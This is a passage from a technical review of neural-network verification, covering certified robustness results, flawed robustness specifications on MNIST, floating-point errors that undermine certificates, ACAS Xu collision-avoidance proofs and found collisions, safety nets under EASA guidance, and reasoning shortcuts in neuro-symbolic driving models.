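| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

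At a radius of 8/255, these networks misclassify almost half of the unaltered photographs and have certificates for only about 35 percent. The newest methods barely outperform interval bounds alone, which researchers introduced for this purpose in the late 2010s. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. SortNet, a network whose design limits how quickly its outputs can change, reached a higher certified accuracy of 40.4 percent.

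Much of the apparent progress at smaller radii depends on tuning. Most earlier papers reported a single point on the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, often after manual tuning. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search with 300 training runs for each method on each task, and mapped the best trade-offs they found. On TinyImageNet, an earlier benchmark had given SABR 30.6 percent standard and 21.0 percent certified accuracy, well behind MTL-IBP's 36.0 and 27.7. After retuning, SABR had the higher standard accuracy, at 42.1 percent against 39.8, while MTL-IBP had the higher certified accuracy, at 30.7 percent against 27.4.

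Retuned MTL-IBP also has a higher certified accuracy on TinyImageNet than AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues had presented as the best method two months earlier. CC-DIST is also sensitive to training details. Its published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 64.6 percent, but it reached only 59.8 percent when Melis and colleagues trained it with their own teacher and the settings they chose for AD-CERT. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

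The retuned figures are also too high as estimates for new images. Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice in the field and chose the settings that worked best on the test images. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using images held out from the training data instead, the trade-offs were almost always worse.

Certified accuracy is measured on test images whose correct labels are known. A user can run the verifier on a new photograph and may learn that no small change would alter the predicted class, but this would not show that the class is correct.

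### When a permitted change makes a different digit

Certificates look far more impressive on MNIST's handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.3, AD-CERT reaches 94.0 percent certified accuracy, and so do interval bounds alone after retuning. But 0.3 is almost a third of the way from black to white, and changes of that size can alter what a picture shows.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a network with a proven accuracy of 87 percent at an even larger radius, 0.4. They looked for changes within that radius that would make people see a different digit. Their program took a test image and searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved each pixel towards the training image by at most 0.4. One of the researchers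 also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70 percent of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. At a radius of 0.4, 37 percent of the automated changes and 88 percent of the handmade ones succeeded.

The certified network gave 96 percent of the automated images their original label. Its answers matched the human labels on only 63 percent of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60 percent) and on 12 percent of the handmade images. A network that always kept the original label would have scored about the same, so the certified network was wrong because it did what its certificate guaranteed.

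The proof was correct, but the specification treated every image within 0.4 of a 3 as a 3, including some that people read as a 5. The problem would be obvious at a radius of 0.5, because an evenly grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, lies within that radius of every possible image and would have to count as both a 3 and a 5. At 0.4, typical digits do not produce this contradiction, so a network can satisfy the specification and still score well on the test set.

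Ordinary test images don't reveal the error because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits that are almost purely black and white. On such images, a network can rely on features that no permitted change affects. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fairly good way to identify an 8 in MNIST. A change of 0.4 raises a black pixel only to 0.4 and lowers a white one only to 0.6, so the count stays the same. In general, though, the count is a poor guide to whether a person would see an 8.

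Networks without protection did better on the altered images. At a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network matched the human label on 33 percent of the images in which people saw a new digit, while a network trained on attacks of that size matched none. These percentages come from few images, because only about a quarter of the changes at 0.3 made people see a new digit, but protected networks also did worse at 0.4.

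### Why no simple distance is correct

Solving the problem with a better measure of distance is difficult. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

The proof has two parts. Someone with an aligned measure can keep one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. The example of the correct digit is always nearest, so this classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives both the same label and 1 otherwise, and this measure is aligned.

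The result means that nobody can write a complete specification of robustness without having already solved the recognition task. A useful guarantee, however, needs only a radius small enough that no change within it alters the true class. Such a rule can be correct, but it leaves out many harmless changes. For example, shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels turns some black pixels white, so the shifted image lies far outside any reasonable radius even though it shows the same digit.

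Choosing a smaller radius therefore removes errors from the specification but also narrows the guarantee. For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 that reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. The radii in the table above are well below these values, though this does not prove them safe for every image. On MNIST, researchers still report results at 0.3. At that radius, 21 percent of the automated changes and 26 percent of the handmade ones made people see a different digit, so some images that those certificates cover should have a different label.

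A smaller radius does not remove every side effect of training. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 0.2 were also worse than an ordinary network at noticing when a change of 0.3 or more had produced a new digit. This would not make any certificate at 0.2 false, but the network would be less sensitive to real differences between digits.

Data augmentation, the addition of altered copies of the training images, also helps. The researchers rotated and shifted each digit slightly before attacking it. This made it harder to train networks that ignored large changes, and the networks agreed with people more often. But those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

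### Real numbers and floating-point programs

Even with a suitable radius, a certificate may not apply to the program that runs, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits.

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so a computer that works from left to right gets 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In the 64-bit format it gets 1. The order of addition also matters: 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. A network adds thousands of products in each layer, and the order can depend on the processor, the software and the number of images the network handles at once.

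Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to refute certificates from an exact verifier, MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then found the altered version that came closest to changing the class, and made tiny random changes to it to try to make the real program give a different answer. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. A less exact verifier, CROWN, could not certify any of the darkened MNIST images, so the method found no false CROWN certificates on that network.

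Darkened images at the edge of a guarantee are unusual, but an attack can also work on unaltered test images. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for images just inside the computed radius that an MNIST network classified differently, and succeeded for up to 15 percent of images. Rounding in the distance calculation partly explains that figure. When they used a safe upper limit on the distance, the success rate fell but stayed above zero.

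Many of these violations have little practical importance, because an image that is inside the radius only at the thirteenth decimal place is practically no different from one just outside it. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not reliably prevent the violations. Jin and colleagues show that the error depends on the network and the data, and that in some cases a margin of 0.1 is not enough.

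The most informative test is in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). It examines a certifier whose code has been formally proved correct, but which assumes that the network computes with real numbers. The certifier limits the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A radius of 0.3 is therefore much smaller than before, about 0.011 per pixel if the change is spread evenly over a digit.

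Murray found false certificates for three networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, an attack on every certified test image found none. This does not prove that none exist, but rounding errors in these networks were tiny compared with the margin by which most images passed.

Murray then changed the weights of the MNIST network to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. With real numbers, the two changes almost exactly cancel. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. Adding a million to a neuron's value and subtracting it again therefore turns 0.03 into 0 and 0.04 into 0.0625.

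The altered network was 98.33 percent accurate, down from 98.40 percent. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the attack showed that at least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on pictures of clothing and at least 370 on CIFAR-10. A buyer therefore cannot rely on such a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier, even if the certifier has no bugs.

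A supplier could also hide much worse behaviour. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a neuron to an MNIST network that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and used its output to switch the network between two modes. The network was 98.11 percent accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 percent accurate with 32-bit numbers. They tested eight verifiers, each at a precision that kept the network in its normal mode, and all eight issued false certificates.

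Another of their networks switched behaviour depending on the order of addition. On one graphics processor, the network's accuracy was 0.11 percent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at once. All the verifiers detected this version because their bounds happened to cover both results. They all missed a version in which very few orders trigger the bad behaviour, but none of the eight computing set-ups in the study triggered it either.

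### Certificates for the program that runs

Murray addresses this by calculating how far rounding could move the scores for any image within the radius, and issuing a certificate only if the score gap is large enough to absorb that shift as well. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier tests and takes a few thousandths of a second per image.

For 32-bit networks, the stricter check lowered certified accuracy from 95.4 to 95.2 percent on MNIST, but from 36.0 to 17.0 percent on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5 percent. With 64-bit numbers, the check removed no certificates. The method assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately in the standard way, but some specialised processors do not. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it has no such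 proof.

Another approach is to verify the network's code directly, with tools designed for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, a 2025 study of such tools, notes that earlier attempts had mixed results and that the tools scale poorly to large networks. Murray reports that the networks in a benchmark for these tools have at most 170,000 weights, and that the tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.

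Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that the program can round away any numerical error and match the verifier exactly. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network. For instance, interval bounds would cover the real program if it always added numbers in the same order and the verifier used that order, precision and rounding method. The certificate would then apply only to that set-up, and engineers would need a new one if they changed the processor, the software or even the number of images the network handles at once.

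## Aircraft collision avoidance and the step from network to system

A certificate for an image covers one answer, but a controller produces a new answer every second, and each one changes the situation that follows. Researchers have studied this problem on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises a drone when to turn. In 2017 they proved that the prototype's networks follow many rules, but in 2022 two researchers showed that the same networks could still steer a drone into another aircraft.

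### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The system's designers had calculated the best advice for a vast number of encounters and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for many drones' computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement that needs less than 3 megabytes. It consists of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The networks only approximate the table, so their advice can differ from the table's.

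Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction as seen from the drone, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their safe separation in altitude determine which network runs. The previous advice has five possible values, and the designers chose nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds.

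The network scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak turns to the left and right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns to the left and right at 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

### Ten rules for single decisions

Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules, which the field calls properties, and checked each with their verifier, Reluplex, on the networks for which they required it. The times in the table are the times until loss of vertical separation:

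| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | All 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | The 36 used after a turn | 1 proved, 35 broken |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | All proved |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: advise a turn | 42 | All proved |
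| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 (after "clear of conflict", 0 s) | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 (after "clear of conflict", 0 s) | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 (after "clear of conflict", 100 s) | Undecided |
| 8. Large vertical separation: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 (after weak left, 100 s) | Broken |
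| 9. Intruder nearby: strong left | 1 (after weak right, 5 s) | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 (after strong left, 20 s) | Proved |

Altogether, Reluplex proved the property in 130 of 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in five. It calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee correct results.

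The violations differ in importance. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also found, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising one turn, they may advise another even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 still became a common test for repair methods. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), for example, repairs all 34 networks that it counts as violating the property, one fewer than Reluplex counted.

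Property 3 sounds like the most important one. It applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading. The drone must also be flying at 980 feet per second or more (about 1,075 kilometres per hour) and the intruder at 960 or more. The three exempt networks handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

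At these speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so two aircraft at the same altitude will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. The property also permits a turn in either direction. Proving the property rules out one absurd piece of advice, but it doesn't show that the drone will avoid the other aircraft.

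### Making the networks obey

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Art*, developed a training method that aims to produce networks with such guarantees. It adds a term called the correctness loss to the training loss. If this term reaches zero, the network provably satisfies the specification, but training may never bring it to zero.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) leaves the network unchanged and adds a layer that reorders its scores. The layer checks which properties apply to the input, finds an order of the five options that satisfies them all, and rearranges the scores to match. Where possible, the new order keeps the network's top option first. If no order satisfies all the properties, the layer gives no advice.

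When property 2 applies, "clear of conflict" must not rank last. Leino and colleagues reverse the scores so that the highest is best, and give an example in which "clear of conflict" scores 100 and the four turns score 900, 300, 140 and 500. The layer rearranges these scores, giving 300 to "clear of conflict" and 900, 140, 100 and 500 to the turns. The first turn is still the advice, but "clear of conflict" is no longer last. The order below first place matters because the intruder's exact position is uncertain, so the full system averages the scores over several possible positions.

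The layer can enforce nine of the ten properties. Property 1 limits the size of a score instead of its rank, so reordering cannot enforce it. Leino and colleagues also prove that if the properties always allow the correct advice, the layer never replaces correct advice with wrong advice.

The comparison of the two methods covered all 45 networks. Because the original training data are not public, it used 5,000 random inputs per network and treated the original network's advice as correct. With both methods, all 45 networks satisfied the properties. ART's networks agreed with the originals on about 94 percent of inputs, and the self-correcting networks agreed on 100 percent.

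ART's drop of nearly six points therefore measures how often the advice changed, and a change is not always for the worse. The added layer's perfect score means that no test input required a different first choice. Inputs that require one do exist, because any correction for property 8 has to change the advice. The layer adds about a quarter of a millisecond to each decision.

In a second test, a network predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide, and 500 rules required its predictions to be stable near particular inputs. The original network was 99.9 percent accurate and provably satisfied 328 of the rules. ART raised that number to 481 but lowered accuracy to 96.8 percent, while the added layer enforced all 500 with no loss of accuracy.

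### Searching backwards from a collision

A drone can satisfy every property and still collide, because none of the properties is about collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove directly that the system prevents collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, a drone that follows all advice exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions favour the system, so a collision under them is strong evidence against the system.

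Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, outside the system's range. A collision here means they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. All situations in one grid cell give the network the same input, so running it once determines its advice for the whole cell, without any analysis of its internal calculations.

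The search begins with all possible collisions, which Bak and Tran divided into 1,267,200 small regions. Each region specifies a range of positions, speeds and headings, the last advice before the collision, and whether the difference in altitude was changing.

For each region, the program calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier. It can do this exactly because the last advice determines how the drone turned. For example, if that advice was a strong right turn, the drone was pointing 3 degrees further left one second earlier.

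The program then checks whether the system would have given this advice. The earlier positions may cover several grid cells, and any of five networks may have been running, depending on the advice before that. The program runs each of these networks on each cell and keeps the cell in the search if the output is a strong right turn. Otherwise, the drone would have flown differently, so the program discards that route to the collision.

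The program repeats these steps from the remaining cells, going back one second at a time. If it reaches a cell in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. If no cells remain, no encounter can end in that region. Eliminating every region proves that the rounded system is safe.

A path may exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore replay it from the start using the original networks and exact inputs. They make the grid finer and search again if the aircraft miss each other.

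### Collisions in the original system

The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks reproduced it. In one case the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone is too slow to escape. A longer range might solve this.

In a more worrying case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind a drone flying at 114, and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path. When the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart, the system advises a weak right turn, then keeps the drone turning until it is back in the intruder's path. Fifty-four seconds later the aircraft are 254 feet apart, whereas without the system they would not have collided.

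Proving all ten properties would not have ruled out this collision, because none of them applies at any moment of this flight. Six require a drone at least five times as fast, three require nearly opposite headings, and the last concerns aircraft far apart in altitude.

More rules of the same kind would help only if they also covered what happens next. A weak right turn at 54,500 feet would be harmless if the drone then flew straight, but its safety depends on what the system advises during the next minute, which a rule about one output does not cover.

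In a third case, a slow intruder collides with a slow drone after 159 seconds. The advice switches from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. At that point the number for its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the direction itself has hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. Their search proved that the collision can happen, but they had to examine the flight to find a possible cause that engineers could fix.

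### What simulations missed

An earlier evaluation of the prototype used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 with changing altitude. A batch contained 17.07 collisions on average in level flight and 0.07 with changing altitude, so a typical batch with changing altitude contained none.

The simulations also missed whole classes of collision. In the simulated collisions, the drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found collisions at 882 and 964 feet per second. The one at 964 barely counts as a collision, because the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart.

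The low counts do suggest that collisions are rare, at least when speeds and directions are random. Evaluators often compare the number of collisions with and without a system, and this system might do well on that measure. But the measure can hide collisions that the system itself causes, like the one from behind.

### A proof about the right property

Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. This time the search eliminated every region, which proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system prevents collisions for every intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second and every direction of approach. The search covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

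This guarantee is far more useful to an operator than the proof of property 3, because it concerns the system's purpose. It also has a clear boundary, since the proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the search found the collision at 964 feet per second.

The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs. Engineers could install that version, usually with a small loss of performance. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

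All these results concern an early prototype. They do not show that the ACAS Xu standard, which appeared in 2020, has the same faults.

### Safety nets

The lookup table gives engineers a complete list of the answers they want, which they lack for most networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use it to correct every mistake a network makes on the table's grid. They run the trained network on every grid point and, wherever it is wrong, store the correct advice in a smaller table. In flight, the program rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the smaller table. If it finds an entry, it uses the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network's.

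The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, even if the network is poor. A worse network just needs a longer list of corrections. The researchers train and test on the same data, which would normally be a serious error but is reasonable here because the network has to memorise a known table instead of generalising to new cases.

Safety nets were built for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The networks alone were right at 99.65 and 97.77 percent of grid points, respectively. With the corrections, the systems occupy about 5 and 223 megabytes and need less than a tenth of a millisecond per decision.

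Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes or more that a table for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, would need. That comparison is too generous, because the simplified systems have only about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points. A plain table with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 and 35 megabytes, less than the safety nets. A more compact format could reduce the larger safety net to an estimated 20 megabytes. The real test of the method would be the full ACAS Xu standard, which they estimate has about 1.2 billion situations for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in their version.

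The guarantee also applies only at grid points. Between them, the system uses the advice for the nearest point, which may not suit the exact situation. A 2021 version used verifiers to establish agreement across continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and with no time left before loss of vertical separation.

Agreement with the table does not prove that the aircraft stay apart, either. If the table's advice leads to a collision, the safety net will reproduce that advice. A backward search should be able to check for this, since a safety net also gives the same advice throughout each grid cell.

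### Assurance and explainability in European guidance

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, treats learning assurance and explainability as separate foundations of trustworthy AI in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Learning assurance includes evidence that a trained model meets its requirements and will perform as expected on new inputs.

Christensen and colleagues match their method to the guidance's individual objectives. One objective requires developers to state how much worse a model might perform on new data than on the data they used to develop it. For a safety net, this difference is zero on the grid, because the developers have checked every point. Other objectives require developers to verify both the trained model and the installed version against the requirements, which the same check does.

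The objectives they discuss concern learning assurance and implementation. A safety net can meet these objectives even if nobody can explain why the network selects a left turn over a right one, so a developer would need other evidence for explainability.

In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on the next version of the guidance. The new version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and covers systems with higher levels of automation. The agency has also made its first proposal for formal rules on AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the proposal aims for systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable".

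## Driving models that obey the rules with the wrong concepts

The collision avoidance rules refer to numbers that the networks receive as input, such as the intruder's distance. A rule about pedestrians has to refer to a concept that a network extracts from an image, so the rule applies to whatever activates that concept, which may not be a pedestrian.

The standard example uses BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images labelled with the correct driving action. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that learns only from the correct actions can learn to report a red light whenever the image contains either one. It always stops when the rule requires it, but it gives a false reason when it stops for a pedestrian.

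Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) defined it formally and identified four causes in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. A reasoning shortcut is harder to notice than the vacuous solutions described earlier because the model makes the right decision every time.

### A network for the concepts, rules for the action

The model has two stages. A network called the concept extractor gives each concept a probability, and a fixed inference layer uses the rules to derive the action. The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018 that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. If each combination of concepts c leads to exactly one action y, DeepProbLog computes the probability of an action for an image x as

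p(y | x) = the sum of p(c | x) over all combinations c that lead to y.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". The car may go only if both are absent. If the two concepts are independent, the probability that both are absent is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

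For any given combination of concepts, an action that contradicts the rules has probability zero, so the rules are a hard constraint on how concepts lead to actions. No such constraint links the image to the concepts. Labels for concepts are expensive, so training usually adjusts the concept extractor only to make the correct action more probable.

Write r for the probability of "red light" and p for that of "pedestrian". The probability of "stop" is

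1 − (1 − r) × (1 − p).

Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and a network assigns them probabilities r and p. The probability of stopping is then r + p − rp. For an image of a pedestrian, the correct values r = 0.01 and p = 0.99 give 0.9901, but the wrong values r = 0.99 and p = 0.01 give the same result and the same loss. Training can even reinforce the mistake. The slope of the stopping probability is 1 − p with respect to r and 1 − r with respect to p, so at r = 0.6 and p = 0.3 the slopes are 0.7 and 0.4. A network that slightly favours "red light" at the start is therefore pushed more strongly towards it.

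### A definition and three small cases

Write g for the true combination of concepts in an image, α for the function that turns it into the combination the network reports, and β for the rules. A correct extractor leaves every g unchanged. Any other α is a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

This version of the definition assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. A model can also mix several such functions, for example by outputting "pedestrian" with probability 0.5 and "red light" otherwise.

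The driving rule's two concepts can combine in four ways. "Neither" leads to "go", and the other three combinations lead to "stop". A function fits all the labels if it maps "neither" to itself and each of the other three combinations to any of those three. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such functions, and only one is correct. The other 26 still give the right action for every possible image, so collecting more images of the same kind would not rule them out.

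The smallest case uses two bits, each shown in a picture. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If one network reads each picture separately, it has four possible readings:

| Reading | Picture of 0 | Picture of 1 | Labels it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | All |
| Swapped | 1 | 0 | All |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | Only when the bits are equal |
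| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | Only when the bits are equal |

Two of the four readings are perfect, and no number of labelled pairs can show which one the network has learned.

In the third case, the network sees pictures of two handwritten digits and learns only from the digits' sum. Suppose the training data contain just two kinds of pair, a 4 with a 5 (sum 9) and a 3 with a 2 (sum 5). The overview gives the example of a network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still gets both sums right. Ten readings fit the first pair and six fit the second, so 60 combinations fit both, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

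The definition of a shortcut does not depend on how the model enforces the rules. Marconato and colleagues point out that DeepProbLog, semantic loss and fuzzy-logic methods all share the shortcuts in which the model always reports the same combination of concepts for a given true combination. Replacing a soft constraint with a hard one therefore does not remove them.

### When the rules change

Shortcuts do no harm if someone needs only correct actions under the original rules, but they matter when someone reuses the concepts. In the 2023 paper's example, engineers install the car's concept extractor in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. A person steps out, the extractor outputs "red light" and no pedestrian, and applying the rules correctly to that output lets the ambulance go.

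The same happens with digits. A network that reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets their sum right, but on a new task that requires their product, it gives 18 instead of 20. The confusion can also affect concepts added later. If engineers train the car to recognise stop signs, which also require it to stop, the extractor may merge them with its faulty "red light" concept.

Proofs about concepts have a similar problem. Engineers sometimes use a trained extractor to define "pedestrian" when they verify a different driving system. If that extractor has learned a shortcut, the proof will be about a specification nobody intended.

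Besides the guarantee, the two-stage design partly explains each action, because anyone can trace the action back through the rules to the concepts. The trace is accurate for the second stage, where the concept named "red light" was on and the rules turned it into "stop". But the designer chose that name, and training did not make the concept match it. A person comparing the explanation with the image would notice that there is no red light, but checking many images this way amounts to labelling the concepts by hand.

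### Four causes

The rules are one cause of shortcuts, which are possible only when different combinations of concepts get the same label. If the label were the sum of the two bits instead of their exclusive-or, a model that swapped 0 and 1 would read 0 + 0 as 1 + 1 and answer 2, and training would penalize the error.

The training data also matter. In the digit example, adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes all 59 shortcuts. The first pair forces the network to read 5 correctly, which then determines how it reads 4. The second determines how it reads 3, and therefore 2.

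Another cause is the loss, which may not penalise a wrong concept. Designers can add a term that requires a second network to redraw the pictures from the concepts. This rules out reading both 2 and 5 as 4, because the second network could not redraw both digits correctly from the same concept. The term still allows 4, 5, 3 and 2 to be read as 3, 6, 1 and 4, because the four digits stay distinct.

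Finally, shortcuts depend on which functions the network can learn. A network that processes each bit's picture separately has one shortcut under exclusive-or. If it processes both pictures together, it can treat each combination differently, and 16 of its 256 possible functions fit every label. One of those is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

### How many shortcuts a task has

Because these causes are known before training, a designer can count the shortcuts without building a model. If M combinations lead to the same label and the network can learn any function, it can map each combination to any of the M, which gives Mᴹ possible mappings. The number of shortcuts is the product of these counts over all labels, minus one for the correct function.

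The full BDD-OIA rules have 20 yes-or-no concepts and four actions. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, calculated that 812,250 of the 1,048,576 combinations lead to "stop" with no turn permitted. That label alone contributes a factor of 812,250 to the power of 812,250, a number with about 4.8 million digits. Many combinations are impossible, such as a light that is both red and green, but excluding them reduced the number for each label by a factor of only 2.6 to 6.7.

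Xu also found a concept that a model can never learn from the actions. The rules allow the car to go forward if the light is green, if the concept "follow" is on, or if the road is clear. But whenever there is no reason to stop, the road is already clear, so "follow" never affects the action, and a model can get it wrong in every image without changing any action.

For other tasks, designers can use a program called countrss to estimate how many possible functions fit the labels. It represents each function as a grid of zeros and ones and estimates how many grids satisfy a logical formula for fitting the labels. The estimate is close with high probability, but the method assumes that the network extracts each concept separately, because otherwise the formula becomes too large. The program is part of rsbench, which *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*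 (2024) introduced for testing how shortcuts affect models and how well remedies work.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a solver to check whether any shortcut exists. In its simplest example, four pictures show the digits 0 to 3, and the only rules are that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Eight ways of assigning the four digits to the pictures satisfy both rules.

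Labelling the second picture as a 1 leaves two assignments, and labelling the first as well leaves only the correct one. (The paper gives four, which is right only if different pictures may have the same digit.) In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of assignments. But the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every set of rules.

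### When correct labels imply correct concepts

Two theorems in the 2026 overview concern what training on labels can achieve. Yang and colleagues proved the negative one. If some label in the data can come from more than one combination of concepts, and the network can represent any function, then it can predict every label perfectly while its loss on the concepts is arbitrarily large. This holds even with unlimited data, but the theorem does not prove that training will find such a network.

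The positive result, by Wang and colleagues, restricts the network. The input must consist of k separate parts, such as k pictures of digits, and the same network must read each part on its own. When all k parts have the same value, the rules must also give a different label for each value. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. Exclusive-or does not, because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

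Under these conditions, a low error on labels implies a low error on concepts. Suppose 1 percent of all pictures are 3s that the network reads as 5s. If the two pictures in each pair are independent, both will be such 3s in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of pairs, and the network will answer 10 instead of 6. A label error below 0.0001 therefore rules out a mistake this common. The argument depends on pairs of equal digits, so it does not apply when the data contain only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2.

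The theorem guarantees a concept error below ε when the number of examples is roughly proportional to 1/εᵏ, which grows quickly with k. For an error of 1 percent, this factor is 10,000 with two pictures and 10²⁰ with ten. Fewer examples may be enough in practice.

If the count of shortcuts is zero, a further theorem guarantees that every DeepProbLog model that fits the labels perfectly has the correct concepts, assuming unlimited data. So when the rules are unambiguous, the constraint approach works as its designers hoped, and the labels alone are enough to give the concepts their intended meanings.

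### Shortcuts as symmetries

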